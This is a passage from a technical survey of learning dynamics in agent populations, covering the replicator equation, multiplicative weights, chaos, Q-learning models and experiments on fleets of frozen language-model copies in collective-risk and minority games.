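If the slope 1 − a b(1 − b) is between 0 and 1, the deviation shrinks steadily. If it is between −1 and 0, the population overshoots by less each round. If it is below −1, the overshooting grows. The equilibrium therefore becomes unstable when a b(1 − b) exceeds 2. The threshold is a = 8 for b = 0.5 and about 9.5 for b = 0.3. For the search services it is about 8.5, which corresponds to a step size of about 1.07.

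Starting with 80% of agents on A, the rule gives these shares:

| a | Slope at equilibrium | Percentage on A in rounds 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 80, 67, 63, 63, 63, 63, 63, 63 |
| 7 | −0.64 | 80, 54, 68, 59, 65, 61, 63, 62 |
| 10 | −1.34 | 80, 41, 86, 37, 88, 36, 89, 36 |
| 20 | −3.69 | 80, 11, 100, 68, 43, 97, 3, 100 |

With a = 10, the population ends up in a two-step cycle between 36% and 89% on A. With a = 20, no pattern appears, and a small difference in the starting share can grow large. Two populations that start with 80% and 80.1% on A stay within about two percentage points of each other for ten rounds, but after 17 rounds one has about 60% on A and the other about 4%.

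### When overshooting leads to chaos

*On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) describes what happens for every a and b. Up to the threshold, the population converges from any start that uses both services. Beyond it, if b is exactly one half, the population only swings between two shares that add up to 100%, however large a becomes. For any other b, the rule becomes chaotic once a is large enough.

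Cycles can begin at a much lower value of a than chaos does. For b = 0.45, the two-step cycle begins at a ≈ 8.1 and is replaced by a four-step cycle only at about 25. A three-step cycle appears at about 55.

Li and Yorke proved that a rule of this kind with a three-step cycle has cycles of every length and is chaotic. Their definition of chaos requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close and then separate again, infinitely often. A typical path can still be regular. For the search services with a = 24, the rule is chaotic by this definition, yet almost every start leads to a three-step cycle of about 2%, 100% and 85%.

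Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare multiplicative weights with two other rules that become the same replicator equation when steps are small. In a model of reproduction, the population converges whatever the step size. In a model where agents copy others who did better, the population always converges if b is below one third or above two thirds, but it can become chaotic if b is between about 0.44 and 0.56. The replicator equation for small steps is therefore not enough to predict how a population behaves with large ones.

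Multiplicative weights differs from Q-learning in that it never forgets, so it has no exploration term. A Q-learner that updated both of its Q-values after every round would instead follow

L' = (1 − α)L − a(x − b), with a = 8α/T for the search services

The factor 1 − α moves the rest point from the Nash equilibrium to the quantal response equilibrium and lowers the threshold slightly, from 2 to 2 − α. With α = 0.1 and T = 0.5, a is only 1.6, so the population settles. It would begin to swing only if T fell below about 0.1. Simulations are needed to find out how closely ordinary Q-learners follow these paths.

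### A population of different learners

Agents in a real population would differ. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that such differences need not cancel out the swings. Their agents choose between two routes whose costs are proportional to their traffic, and update by multiplicative weights. Each type of agent has its own learning rate a_i and its own initial probability of taking the first route, and there can be infinitely many types.

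The analysis is possible because all types respond to the same costs. Let S be the running total, over all past rounds, of the population's share on the first route minus b. The log-odds of type i are then always its starting value minus a_i × S. However many types there are, the one number S fixes what all of them do next, and it changes by a simple rule:

S' = S + (population share on the first route) − b

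A mixed population has infinitely many Nash equilibria, because any combination of strategies that averages to b makes the two costs equal. The starting strategies and learning rates determine which equilibrium the population can reach. In the paper's simplest example, b is 0.3 and the population has two types of equal size. One type starts with a 20% chance of taking the first route. The other starts with a 60% chance and learns three times as fast. If both learn slowly enough, they settle at about 17% and 43%, which average to 30%.

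Stability depends on an average over the types, because the slope at the equilibrium is now 1 minus the average of a_i x_i(1 − x_i), where x_i is the equilibrium probability of type i. Since x_i(1 − x_i) is never more than one quarter, the population always converges if every a_i is below 8, a bound that Bielawski and colleagues state in an earlier version of the paper. If all types learn fast enough and b is not one half, the population is chaotic. Bielawski and colleagues prove this by showing that fast learning always produces a three-step cycle in S.

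They also simulated 999 types with learning rates from 6 to 42 and a wide spread of starting strategies. After 20,000 rounds, the types were still changing erratically from round to round. This diversity did not stabilize the population because every agent still reacted to the same two costs at the same time.

### What the averages hide

Although the population never settles, Bielawski and colleagues prove that its average share on the first route converges to b over time, and that the average costs of the two routes both converge to their common cost at the Nash equilibrium. This holds for any mixture of types, any learning rates and any starting point, even when the population is chaotic.

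This happens because the running total S stays within fixed limits. If S becomes very large, the first route has had too much traffic for a long time, so nearly all agents avoid it and S falls. If S becomes very negative, nearly all agents take the first route and S rises. After n rounds, the average share differs from b by the change in S divided by n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows.

Bielawski and colleagues see this as a mathematical version of a known result from simulations of the El Farol bar problem, in which attendance keeps fluctuating but its average settles at the equilibrium.

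In the search-service example, the share on A alternates between 36.4% and 88.6% in the two-step cycle, averaging 62.5%. It also averages 62.5% in the three-step cycle. In both cycles, the average delay is 3.5 seconds on each service, as at the Nash equilibrium. An observer who saw only these averages would miss the cycling and conclude that the agents had settled and that none of them could gain by switching.

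In fact the agents are worse off in the cycles than at the Nash equilibrium, where the average search takes 3.5 seconds. It takes about 4.0 seconds in the two-step cycle and about 5.0 in the three-step cycle. The average delay of each service counts every round equally, but most searches happen on whichever service is crowded in that round. Bielawski and colleagues find the same kind of loss in their game, where agents do worse on average whenever the population fails to settle. The loss does not rise steadily with disorder, and in some of their simulations agents did better under chaos than in a regular cycle. In the zero-sum chaos of Sato and colleagues, by contrast, the players still earned their equilibrium payoffs on average.

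The result for averages applies only to the whole population. In the example with two types, each type's own average usually differed from its equilibrium value. The result also depends on agents that never forget. For Q-learners that update both Q-values, the long-run average share on A would be 0.625 − (T/8) × (average of L), which is close to the Nash equilibrium only when T is small. Copies with a fixed rule keep no running total that would correct their average. The copies described earlier, whose share on A swings between 10% and 90%, average 50% on A, so B is slower than A on average for as long as they run.

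## How well the equation describes simulated Q-learners

We should check how well the equation describes Q-learners before applying it to copies of a language model. Simulated Q-learners often move at a different speed and along a different path than the equation predicts, and they sometimes end up somewhere else.

In 2010, Kaisers and Tuyls reported in *Frequency Adjusted Multi-Agent Q-learning* that two ordinary Q-learners playing a game could deviate from the paths the equation predicted. They traced the mismatch to how often an agent updates each Q-value. Hu and colleagues recount that Kaisers and Tuyls argued the predicted behaviour was more desirable than the actual behaviour, and so changed the algorithm rather than the equation.

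Their variant multiplies the learning rate for action i by β/x_i, capped at 1, where β is a small constant. With β = 0.05, the factor is 0.1 for an action the agent takes half the time and 0.5 for one it takes 10% of the time, so the Q-value estimates for both actions move at the same average speed. An action taken 1% of the time would need a factor of 5 but gets only 1, so the correction is incomplete for very rare actions.

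### Two agents with the same policy

Hu and colleagues returned to the original algorithm and asked whether the equation suits large populations of ordinary Q-learners. They object that it describes an agent by its policy alone, although agents with the same policy can have different Q-values. They also object that it assumes an agent updates every Q-value at every step.

The example of the two search services shows how these objections combine. Suppose two agents have α = 0.1 and T = 0.5. The first, from the earlier Q-learning example, expects a search to take three seconds on A and four on B. The second expects five and six. Both expect A to be one second faster, so their policies are identical. Each agent then chooses A and waits 4.2 seconds.

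| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Q_A and Q_B before | −3 and −4 | −5 and −6 |
| Chance of choosing A before | 88% | 88% |
| Q_A after the search | −3.12 | −4.92 |
| Chance of choosing A after | 85% | 90% |

The same result makes the first agent less likely to choose A and the second more likely, because 4.2 seconds is worse than the first agent's estimate and better than the second's. The second agent would have learned more from trying B, which takes 2.8 seconds, but it had only a 12% chance of choosing B. Averaged over both choices, the second agent's preference for A grows slightly, even though A is slower.

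If both agents had updated both Q-values, the difference between Q_A and Q_B would have shrunk from 1 to 0.76 for each agent, giving each an 82% chance of choosing A next time. The overall level of an agent's Q-values cancels out in that case, so the equation can omit it. For these two agents, the equation gives about 83% after one step. Neither agent's actual probability of choosing A changes that much, and one changes in the opposite direction.

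### A thousand simulated agents

Hu and colleagues compared the equation with simulations of 1,000 Q-learners, repeating each simulation 100 times. In the first comparison, all agents started with the same Q-values and played a public goods game, in which cooperating benefits everyone but defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff. The equation's prediction for the speed of convergence was noticeably wrong, even though the agents started out identical and the game has only one Nash equilibrium.

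The equation predicted the wrong outcome in the second comparison. Each agent chose between a Mac and a Windows computer, and a Mac became more valuable as more agents used one. If m is the share of agents on Mac, the reward for choosing Mac was 0.5 + m. The reward for choosing Windows was 1 − 1.5m up to time 10 and 1.5 − m after that. Mac was therefore the better choice at first if more than 20% of agents used it, but after time 10 the threshold was 50%.

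The agents' initial Q-values varied, averaging −0.5 for Mac and 0 for Windows, which put about 23% of the agents on Mac. According to the equation, Mac's share grows from the start and passes 50% after about seven steps, just in time for the change in payoffs, so the population ends up on Mac, but in all 100 simulation runs it ended up on Windows.

The cause is the same as in the example with two agents. At the start, choosing Mac gives a reward of 0.73 and choosing Windows about 0.66, both well above what most agents expect. An agent with the average starting Q-values has an 18% chance of choosing Mac. In one step, its estimate for Windows rises by 0.054 on average and its estimate for Mac by only 0.022, because it rarely chooses Mac. Its preference for Windows therefore grows while Mac is still the better choice, and by time 10 it is too late for that preference to reverse.

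When Hu and colleagues kept the payoffs constant, so that Mac needed only 20% throughout, a population that started with about 25% on Mac eventually moved towards Mac. But Mac's share first fell for about 50 steps, whereas the equation predicted a quick rise from the start. The fall disappeared when they made the agents choose more randomly, which gave them more experience with the less popular product.

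### Q-values as a flow

The replacement that Hu and colleagues propose keeps track of how Q-values are distributed across the population. Picture a map on which an agent's position shows its two Q-values, with Q_A running from west to east and Q_B from south to north. Ten thousand agents form a cloud of points, and learning moves each point. An agent at position (q_A, q_B) moves east or west at the average speed

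v_A = α × p_A(q) × (r_A − q_A)

and north or south at a speed given by the same formula for B. Here p_A(q) is the probability that an agent with those Q-values chooses A. The factor p_A is what the older derivation left out.

If f(q, t) is the density of agents at each position, the density changes only because agents move in or out:

∂f/∂t + ∂(f v_A)/∂q_A + ∂(f v_B)/∂q_B = 0

Physicists call this a continuity equation and use it for quantities such as mass, which can move but cannot appear or vanish. The population state is the average of p_A over the cloud. It determines the rewards, which determine how every part of the cloud moves next. The model's predictions closely matched the simulated population for every game and starting distribution that Hu and colleagues tried, including the one in which the older equation predicted the wrong product.

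The model assumes a smooth distribution of Q-values and works well with hundreds of agents or more, but it may be inaccurate with only dozens. In the model, two agents with identical Q-values always stay identical, but in a simulation they could diverge because one happens to try A and the other B. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier, more general version that covers several learning methods but requires every agent to use the same method with the same learning rate and temperature.

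Hu and colleagues say that the older replicator equation is still accurate if agents update all their Q-values together, either by playing many times between updates or by using the frequency-adjusted variant of Q-learning. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, cite earlier work by Barfuss in which the match was good when agents collected about 1,000 to 10,000 plays before each update, but not when they collected fewer.

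Both models have the same rest points. Exploration keeps p_A and p_B above zero, so an agent still stops moving only when both its Q-values are correct. For identical Q-learners with T = 0.5, the search services still have a stable rest point with 60% of agents on A. Near this point, however, most of a deviation in the share fades at about half the speed that the older equation gives, and a small remainder at about a tenth of that speed.

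### Cooperation that does not last

A rest point can also lose its stability when agents update only one Q-value at a time. Goll and colleagues show this for two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Their agents use the full version of Q-learning, which adds part of the highest current Q-value to each reward:

Q becomes (1 − α)Q + α(r + γ × highest Q-value)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. If an agent updated both Q-values at once, the γ term would add the same amount to each and would not affect its policy. The older equation therefore omits γ. A real Q-learner updates only the Q-value of the action it took, so γ can affect its policy.

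With T = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.8, the older equation predicts that both agents settle within a few hundred steps and then cooperate about 23% of the time. Goll and colleagues describe a run that started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Soon the agents were cooperating almost all the time, which lasted for about two million steps. Then cooperation collapsed, and one agent almost always defected for another long phase. After that, the agents began to oscillate and never stopped. Anyone who stopped the simulation after a million steps would have concluded that the agents had learned to cooperate.

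The agents had learned very little about defecting. While both cooperate, the Q-value of cooperation approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. The correct value for defection would be 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but an agent can learn this only by defecting. If its Q-value for defection is 3, it defects about once in 160,000 steps, and each defection closes only 1% of the gap between that value and 17. Cooperation lasts until enough of these rare defections have raised the Q-value of defection.

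The oscillations come from the same delay. Suppose the second agent almost always defects. Its Q-value for defection is up to date, but its Q-value for cooperation is too low and rises slowly. Once it catches up, the second agent starts to cooperate more, which raises the first agent's rewards. The first agent defects more often than it cooperates, so its Q-value for defection rises faster and it nearly stops cooperating. This lowers the second agent's rewards and makes it cooperate even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats.

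Goll and colleagues capture all this with a deterministic model. Like Hu and colleagues' model, it multiplies each Q-value's average update by the probability of the action, but it also includes γ. At T = 1, the rest point is stable for γ below about 0.75. Above that, any initial difference between the two agents leads to oscillation. The long phase of cooperation did not occur when the Q-values started at 25 instead of around 0.

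These results depend on using a nonzero discount factor (γ). Goll and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a game with only one situation needs a discount factor, and some studies set it to zero. When Goll and colleagues set γ = 0, the older equation correctly predicted the rest point their simulated agents ended up around, but not the paths they took to get there.

### Learning rules built to fit an equation

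Changing the algorithm to fit the equation, as Kaisers and Tuyls did, should give a closer match. But Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, point out that Kaisers and Tuyls gave an intuitive argument, not a proof, for the connection between their variant and the equation.

Bauer and colleagues designed a rule for which they could prove the connection. It is Cross learning with a small pull towards a fixed mixture of actions c, in which every action has some probability. After each play, the agent makes the usual Cross update with step size θ and also adds θM(c_i − x_i) to the probability of each action i. As θ becomes small, the agents follow a replicator-mutator equation:

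dx_i/dt = x_i [r_i − Σ_k x_k r_k] + M(c_i − x_i)

The constant M sets the strength of the pull, which is similar in role to the exploration term in the Q-learning dynamics but has a simpler form. Bauer and colleagues prove that over any fixed stretch of time, the probability that the agents stray from this equation by more than a given distance goes to zero as θ does. The proof allows for the randomness of individual plays. They also show that, for a class of games that includes all zero-sum games, agents with suitable settings keep returning to any chosen neighbourhood of the Nash equilibrium.

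Bauer and colleagues then tested several rules on zero-sum versions of rock-paper-scissors with three, five and nine actions. The new rule approached the equilibrium in all three. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning did so with three actions, but with five and nine some of its runs went elsewhere. The equation does not predict this, because the Q-learning dynamics converge to a single rest point in any zero-sum game when T is above zero. They note that other settings, such as a different learning rate, might restore convergence, but without a proof nobody knows whether such settings exist or how to find them.

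A proven connection is just as useful when agents fail to converge. In a three-player version of matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. None of the rules reached the equilibrium, and all seemed to end up in a regular cycle. The replicator-mutator equation explains this result for the new rule, since the equilibrium is unstable under that equation when the pull is weak.

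### Whether agents become alike

The older equation can describe a whole population only if the agents' policies match. Whether learning makes different agents' policies more alike depends on the learning rule.

Lahkar and Seymour found that Cross learners can stay different from one another indefinitely. In the search services example, if half the agents choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.35, the share on A is 62.5%, so both services take 3.5 seconds. A Cross learner's average change depends on how far an action's reward differs from the agent's own average reward. Here that difference is zero for every agent, so neither half tends to change on average.

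By contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, prove that all agents in a population approach the same policy under a rule called smooth regret matching. An agent's regret for an action is the payoff that action would have earned minus the payoff of the agent's own strategy, averaged over all past rounds. The agent chooses its actions by applying the softmax rule to its regrets. The variance of regrets within a population shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of rounds, so the standard deviation halves each time t doubles. In simulations with 100 agents per population, the agents converged on a common policy. In a game with several equilibria, their initial differences could still influence which one they reached.

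This happens because every agent learns the payoff each action would have given, including actions it did not take. The difference between an agent's regrets for A and B is therefore the average past difference between the two payoffs, which is the same for every agent apart from the starting values. Averaging shrinks the effect of the starting values over time. The multiplicative-weights agents in the previous section also knew both delays, but they added up payoffs instead of averaging them, so their starting differences never shrank.

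Once regret matchers are nearly alike, their policy follows the Q-learning dynamics with α = 1, but changes more slowly as rounds accumulate. The equation can therefore describe regret matchers better than it describes the ordinary Q-learners for which Tuyls and colleagues derived it.

The 2025 paper also states that differences generally remain under Q-learning. But the continuity equation suggests that they eventually fade if the population state settles and T stays above zero, because all agents' Q-values then move towards the same true rewards. This can take a long time. With α = 0.1, an agent that takes an action 1% of the time needs about 700 steps to halve the error in its estimate of that action's reward, and one that takes it 0.01% of the time needs about 70,000.

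### Before applying the equation to a fleet

All these failures occur in agents that learn by a rule researchers know exactly. Evidence that copies of a language model adjust to results would therefore not be enough to justify using the equation. The copies would also have to fit the equation's assumptions on the details that mattered for Q-learners, such as whether an agent learns about actions it did not take. Copies that see only the delays of their own searches would resemble ordinary Q-learners in this respect, while copies that read a shared record of both delays would be closer to regret matchers.

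The current choice probabilities may also not be enough to predict how a copy will respond to an outcome. Two copies with different contexts might each have an 88% chance of choosing A and still react in opposite ways to a search of 4.2 seconds, as the two Q-learners did. Studies of Q-learners cannot show whether language models behave like this. For Q-learners, at least, the equation predicts a population's possible rest points more reliably than whether the population will reach one, how long that will take, or which one it will reach if there are several.

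## The view that frozen copies only carry out a fixed rule

If the learning rate is zero, the Q-learning dynamics predict no change in behaviour, whatever the rewards. Frozen copies have no learning rate and no Q-values, so on this view these dynamics do not apply to them.

A frozen copy has a reaction rule, a fixed function from what it reads to the probabilities of its actions. If copy i reads the context c_i, it chooses service A with probability π_θ(A | c_i). In a large fleet whose copies draw their answers independently, the share that chooses A is very close to the average of these probabilities. The parameters θ never change, so the average can change only if the contexts do.

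Delays therefore affect the copies' choices only if the copies receive a report of them, and a fixed rule could link that report to any response. A copy might take long delays as a sign that A is popular and choose A more often. A Q-learner could not do this, because a result worse than its estimate for an action always makes it less likely to choose that action.

This argument is an inference from how the two systems work. Experiments are needed to test whether the rules of real models respond to payoffs.

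### Five models and a shared target

Huynh and colleagues tested this with a six-player game in which each player starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what everyone contributed. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, players keep what they did not contribute. Otherwise, they lose everything with a known probability, called the risk.

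If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20. If they contribute nothing, each keeps 36 units on average at a risk of 10%, but 4 at a risk of 90%. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and by contributing 20 units each when it is above 50%.

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five production models. In the first set, six copies of one model played together at eleven risk levels. The table gives the average contribution per player at three of those levels. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers asked the models which strategy has the higher payoff.

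| | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Correct answers about payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 46% |

Four of the models contributed nearly the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%. Grok 4.20 contributed more at 90%, but the difference mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the games. By contrast, human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

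Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when there was no risk, and Luna contributed about the same at every risk above zero. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but caution cannot explain contributing at zero risk, because the money then protects nobody.

The question about payoffs compared giving the equal share throughout in a group that succeeds with keeping everything in a group that fails. The first three models in the table usually identified the option with the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk. At 10% risk, 97% of their answers in the first and fifth rounds favoured keeping everything. The players who gave these answers still contributed 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at 90% risk. Huynh and colleagues call this a gap between answers and play, but do not infer from it what a model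 computes when it makes a move.

Replacing moral language in the prompt with neutral wording left most contributions unchanged. Telling players that only their own cash mattered cut contributions at zero risk to almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but both still contributed about 20 units at 10% risk. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

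### What the rules respond to

The copies did react to the other players. In another 1,000 games, one copy played with five scripted partners who always contributed 0, always 2, always 4, or copied the group. For every model except Grok 4.20, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across the games with constant partners. The risk explained at most 5%, including its interaction with partner type. For a player who always chose the best response, the risk would have explained half of the variation.

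The copies often reacted poorly. Contributing nothing is best when the partners always contribute 0, because the target is out of reach, and when they always contribute 4, because the group reaches it without help. No model did so consistently. A copy that does not know its partners follow a script might reasonably contribute early on to see how they respond. This no longer serves a purpose once the outcome is settled, yet Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed another 8 to 16 units per game after that point. Models played perfectly in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response happened to be the equal split.

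Huynh and colleagues predicted most moves with very simple rules. "Contribute 2 until the outcome is settled, then 0" matched 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's decisions and 86% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. "Contribute 2, but nothing in the last round" matched 94% of Qwen3-235B's. For the other two models, the best rule was to repeat the previous move. They also fitted a decision tree to each model's moves, and it predicted just as well when the risk was left out of its inputs.

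These results support a modified version of the view, in which the rules depend on the history of the game and the round number but hardly on what the player stands to lose. The evidence covers one game, mostly one prompt, and ten games per condition. The researchers chose models that companies might plausibly run in large numbers, and stronger models may respond more to the stakes.

### Selection among fixed rules

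The mixture of models can change even if no copy changes its rule. Huynh and colleagues calculated which model would spread under payoff-biased imitation. In each step, one agent compares itself with another and adopts the other's model with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns on average. New models appear so rarely that the population nearly always consists of a single model. A model's long-run weight is the share of time that the population consists of that model.

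In a population of six, everyone played in the same group, and Qwen3-235B had the largest weight at each risk level tested: 0.89 at 10% risk, 0.66 at 50% and 0.47 at 90%. In a population of 30, where groups of six formed at random, Qwen3-235B had the largest weight only at 10% risk. At 50% and 90%, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had practically all the weight.

The difference comes from whom the agents are compared with. Within a single group, whoever contributes less earns more, because everyone faces the same pool and the same risk. In a group of five Gemini copies and one Qwen copy at 90% risk, the Qwen copy usually skips the last round, which often makes the group miss the target. The Qwen copy averages 9.5 units and the Gemini copies 9.2, although six Gemini copies would have earned 20 each. In a population of six, this small advantage gives the Qwen copy a 26% probability of taking over, compared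 with 17% for a newcomer that is neither better nor worse.

In a population of 30, a Gemini copy meets the only Qwen copy in 17% of its games. It therefore averages about 18.1 units, far more than the Qwen copy, whose chance of taking over is almost zero. The switch from Qwen to Gemini already happens in populations of seven or eight.

Selection in the small population harmed the group. At 90% risk, the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

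The winners also depended on how strongly agents responded to differences in earnings. When they responded only weakly, no model had a weight above 0.34 in the population of six. Different prompt wording might have produced a different winner too. The payoffs all came from the basic prompt, which hints at the equal split, and without that hint Qwen3-235B contributed almost twice as much and always reached the target.

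### How a fixed rule can produce a swing

Copies that follow a fixed rule can still behave unsteadily, because they may react to results that they produced together. In a small example with GPT-5.6 Luna, a copy contributed nothing in the last round in 53% of cases when the other players' usual contributions would be enough to reach the target, but in only 2% of cases when its own contribution was necessary. Skipping makes sense for one copy, but six Luna copies in a group all read the same history, so several may skip at once. Groups that were ahead of schedule before the last round reached the target in only 27% of games, while groups exactly on schedule reached it in 92%.

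The same thing can happen repeatedly in a fleet. Let p(t) be the share of copies on service A in round t, which earlier sections called x. Suppose every copy reads this share, or something that depends only on it, such as the two delays. All copies then choose A with the same probability, F(p(t)). If the fleet is large and the copies draw independently, the next share is very close to that probability:

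p(t + 1) = F(p(t))

A share p* is a rest point if F(p*) = p*. The slope test from multiplicative weights applies here too. If the share starts at p* + d, where d is small, the next share is approximately p* + F′(p*) × d, where F′(p*) is the slope of F at p*. The fleet therefore returns to p* after a small disturbance if the slope is between −1 and 1, and overshoots p* by more each time if the slope is below −1.

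As an example, take two equally good services and the rule

F(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(p − 0.5)))

A copy is less likely to choose A if A was crowded in the last round, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The rest point is 0.5, where the slope is −k/4. With k = 3 the slope is −0.75, and with k = 6 it is −1.5. If 60% of the copies start on A, the shares develop as follows:

| k | Slope at rest point | Percentage on A in rounds 0 to 7 |
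|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.75 | 60, 43, 56, 46, 53, 48, 52, 49 |
| 6 | −1.5 | 60, 35, 71, 23, 84, 12, 91, 8 |

With k = 3, the fleet settles at 50%. With k = 6, it ends up swinging between about 7% and 93%, which cannot happen under the replicator equation with two services.

A fleet of frozen copies, which learns nothing, can be less stable than a population of slow Q-learners. If the services take 1 + 4p and 1 + 4(1 − p) seconds, a copy that applies the softmax rule to the last round's delays follows this F with k = 8/T. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 1 that updated both its Q-values would do the same, because it would remember only the latest result. For k = 6, the temperature is about 1.33. Q-learners with this temperature but a learning rate of 0.1 would settle, since each round moves their estimates only a tenth of the way toward the latest delays. Their slope at the rest point is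 0.75. The frozen copies have the same rest point, but they react to each round in full.

The El Farol bar problem has similar feedback. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) says that low attendance leads more people's forecasts to favour going, and high attendance keeps people away. One simple forecast it mentions is that next week's attendance will equal last week's. If everyone relied on it, the bar would be full one week and empty the next.

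### When a fixed rule can produce chaos

If F falls steadily as p rises, the fleet must eventually settle on one share or swing between two, so cycles of three or more steps and chaos are impossible. Applying a falling function twice gives a rising function, G(p) = F(F(p)), which takes the share in one round to the share two rounds later. If p(2) is above p(0), then p(4) = G(p(2)) is at least as high as G(p(0)) = p(2), and so on. The shares in even rounds therefore only rise or only fall. They cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so they approach a limit, and so do the shares in odd rounds. The fleet settles if the two limits are equal and swings between them if they differ.

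Chaos needs either a rule under which the next round's share on A rises with the current share in one range and falls in another, or copies that respond to more than the last round. Suppose copies avoid A when few others use it, because it seems unpopular, and also when nearly everyone uses it, because it is slow. An extreme version is F(p) = 4p(1 − p), a standard example of a chaotic rule. Under this rule, two fleets that start with 30.0% and 30.1% of copies on A have 45% and 72% on A after eight rounds.

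A longer memory can also stabilize a fleet or produce new patterns. If the copies apply the earlier falling rule to the average share of the last two rounds, the fleet now settles at k = 6, because the average smooths out each swing. The rest point becomes unstable only above k = 8. With k = 10, a fleet that starts with two rounds at 60% approaches a three-step cycle of about 14%, 86% and 50%. The multiplicative-weights agents described earlier, whose weights depend on every past round, can become chaotic in a game with only two services.

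### Mixed fleets

When copies of several models read the same share, their rules average. If a fraction w_j of the copies follows the rule F_j, the next share is

p(t + 1) = Σ_j w_j F_j(p(t))

and the slope of the combined rule is the same weighted average of the individual slopes. Suppose half the copies in the k = 6 fleet are replaced by copies that choose between the services with even odds, whatever they read. These have a slope of zero, so the combined slope is −0.75 and the swing ends. Replacing slightly more than a third of the copies would be enough to bring the slope above −1.

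Mixing copies that follow different rules does not always prevent chaos. If some copies avoid the crowd and others follow it, one rule falls as the crowd grows and the other rises, so their average may fall in some places and rise in others. The average could then meet the condition for chaos even though neither rule does alone.

The minority-game pilot by Chong and colleagues applies this kind of averaging to real models. They mixed copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro with copies of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, eleven in total. In their model, the record of recent winning sides makes each Flash-Lite copy lean slightly towards one side, which it picks with probability ½ + ε. A Pro copy picks the opposite side with probability q. If f is the share of Pro copies, the expected surplus of votes for the side that Flash-Lite prefers, per player, is

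D(f) = 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

D is positive while the Pro copies tend to be in the minority and win, and it turns negative once there are enough of them to form the majority and lose. Chong and colleagues estimated ε = 0.039 from a group of Flash-Lite copies and q = 0.737 from a single Pro copy playing among them. With these values, D reaches zero when Pro copies make up 14% of the group.

In the games, the Pro copies' advantage disappeared when their share reached about 13%. With six Pro copies out of eleven, each earned 0.33 points less per round than a Flash-Lite copy, close to the predicted 0.30. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each mixture had at most three runs and the plausible range for the predicted share was 7% to 25%. A rule that ignores what Flash-Lite does would also produce a similar loss with six Pro copies, 0.28. In a group of only Pro copies, the votes swung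 less than the formula predicts, so their rule may have changed with the group's composition.

### Predicting a fleet from one copy

If a fleet only carries out its reaction rule, we should be able to measure the rule on a single copy and calculate what the fleet will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this for posts spreading through a social network. Their 1,000 agents were copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each copy saw a post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it. It had no memory of earlier decisions.

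They first measured f(m, k), the probability that a copy with k contacts shares the post when m of them have done so, using 200 queries for each combination. A copy decides again whenever another contact shares the post. By the time m contacts have shared it one after another, the probability that the copy has shared it as well is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

A mean-field calculation based on this formula closely matched how far posts spread in the full simulations. It also predicted how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than it predicted. Baumann and Starnini note that this agreement is expected when the measurement includes everything the copies respond to.

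The prediction failed when it used only the fraction of contacts who had shared, without their total number. A copy with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared a post at most 1% of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. For copies with many contacts, the probability sometimes fell slightly as more contacts shared, so real reaction rules are not always monotonic. But the copies could not withdraw a post, so this experiment could not have produced a cycle.

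A similar calculation works for copies that have some memory. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) applied it to naming games, in which agents meet in pairs and try to agree on a word. Its equation tracks the share of copies in each possible memory state. For most models and word pairs, the equation led to a fixed point. For a few, such as "old" and "young" in large populations of Llama copies, the population stayed mixed and kept changing, both in the equation and in direct simulations.

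### Order without memory or communication

In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) used single copies to predict which models could solve a joint task. Each of 81 copies on a grid held one of three roles and had a conflict with every neighbour in the same role. The goal was to remove all conflicts, but a copy could read only its own role and those of its six neighbours. A copy could easily get stuck with one conflict when switching to either other role would give it two or three.

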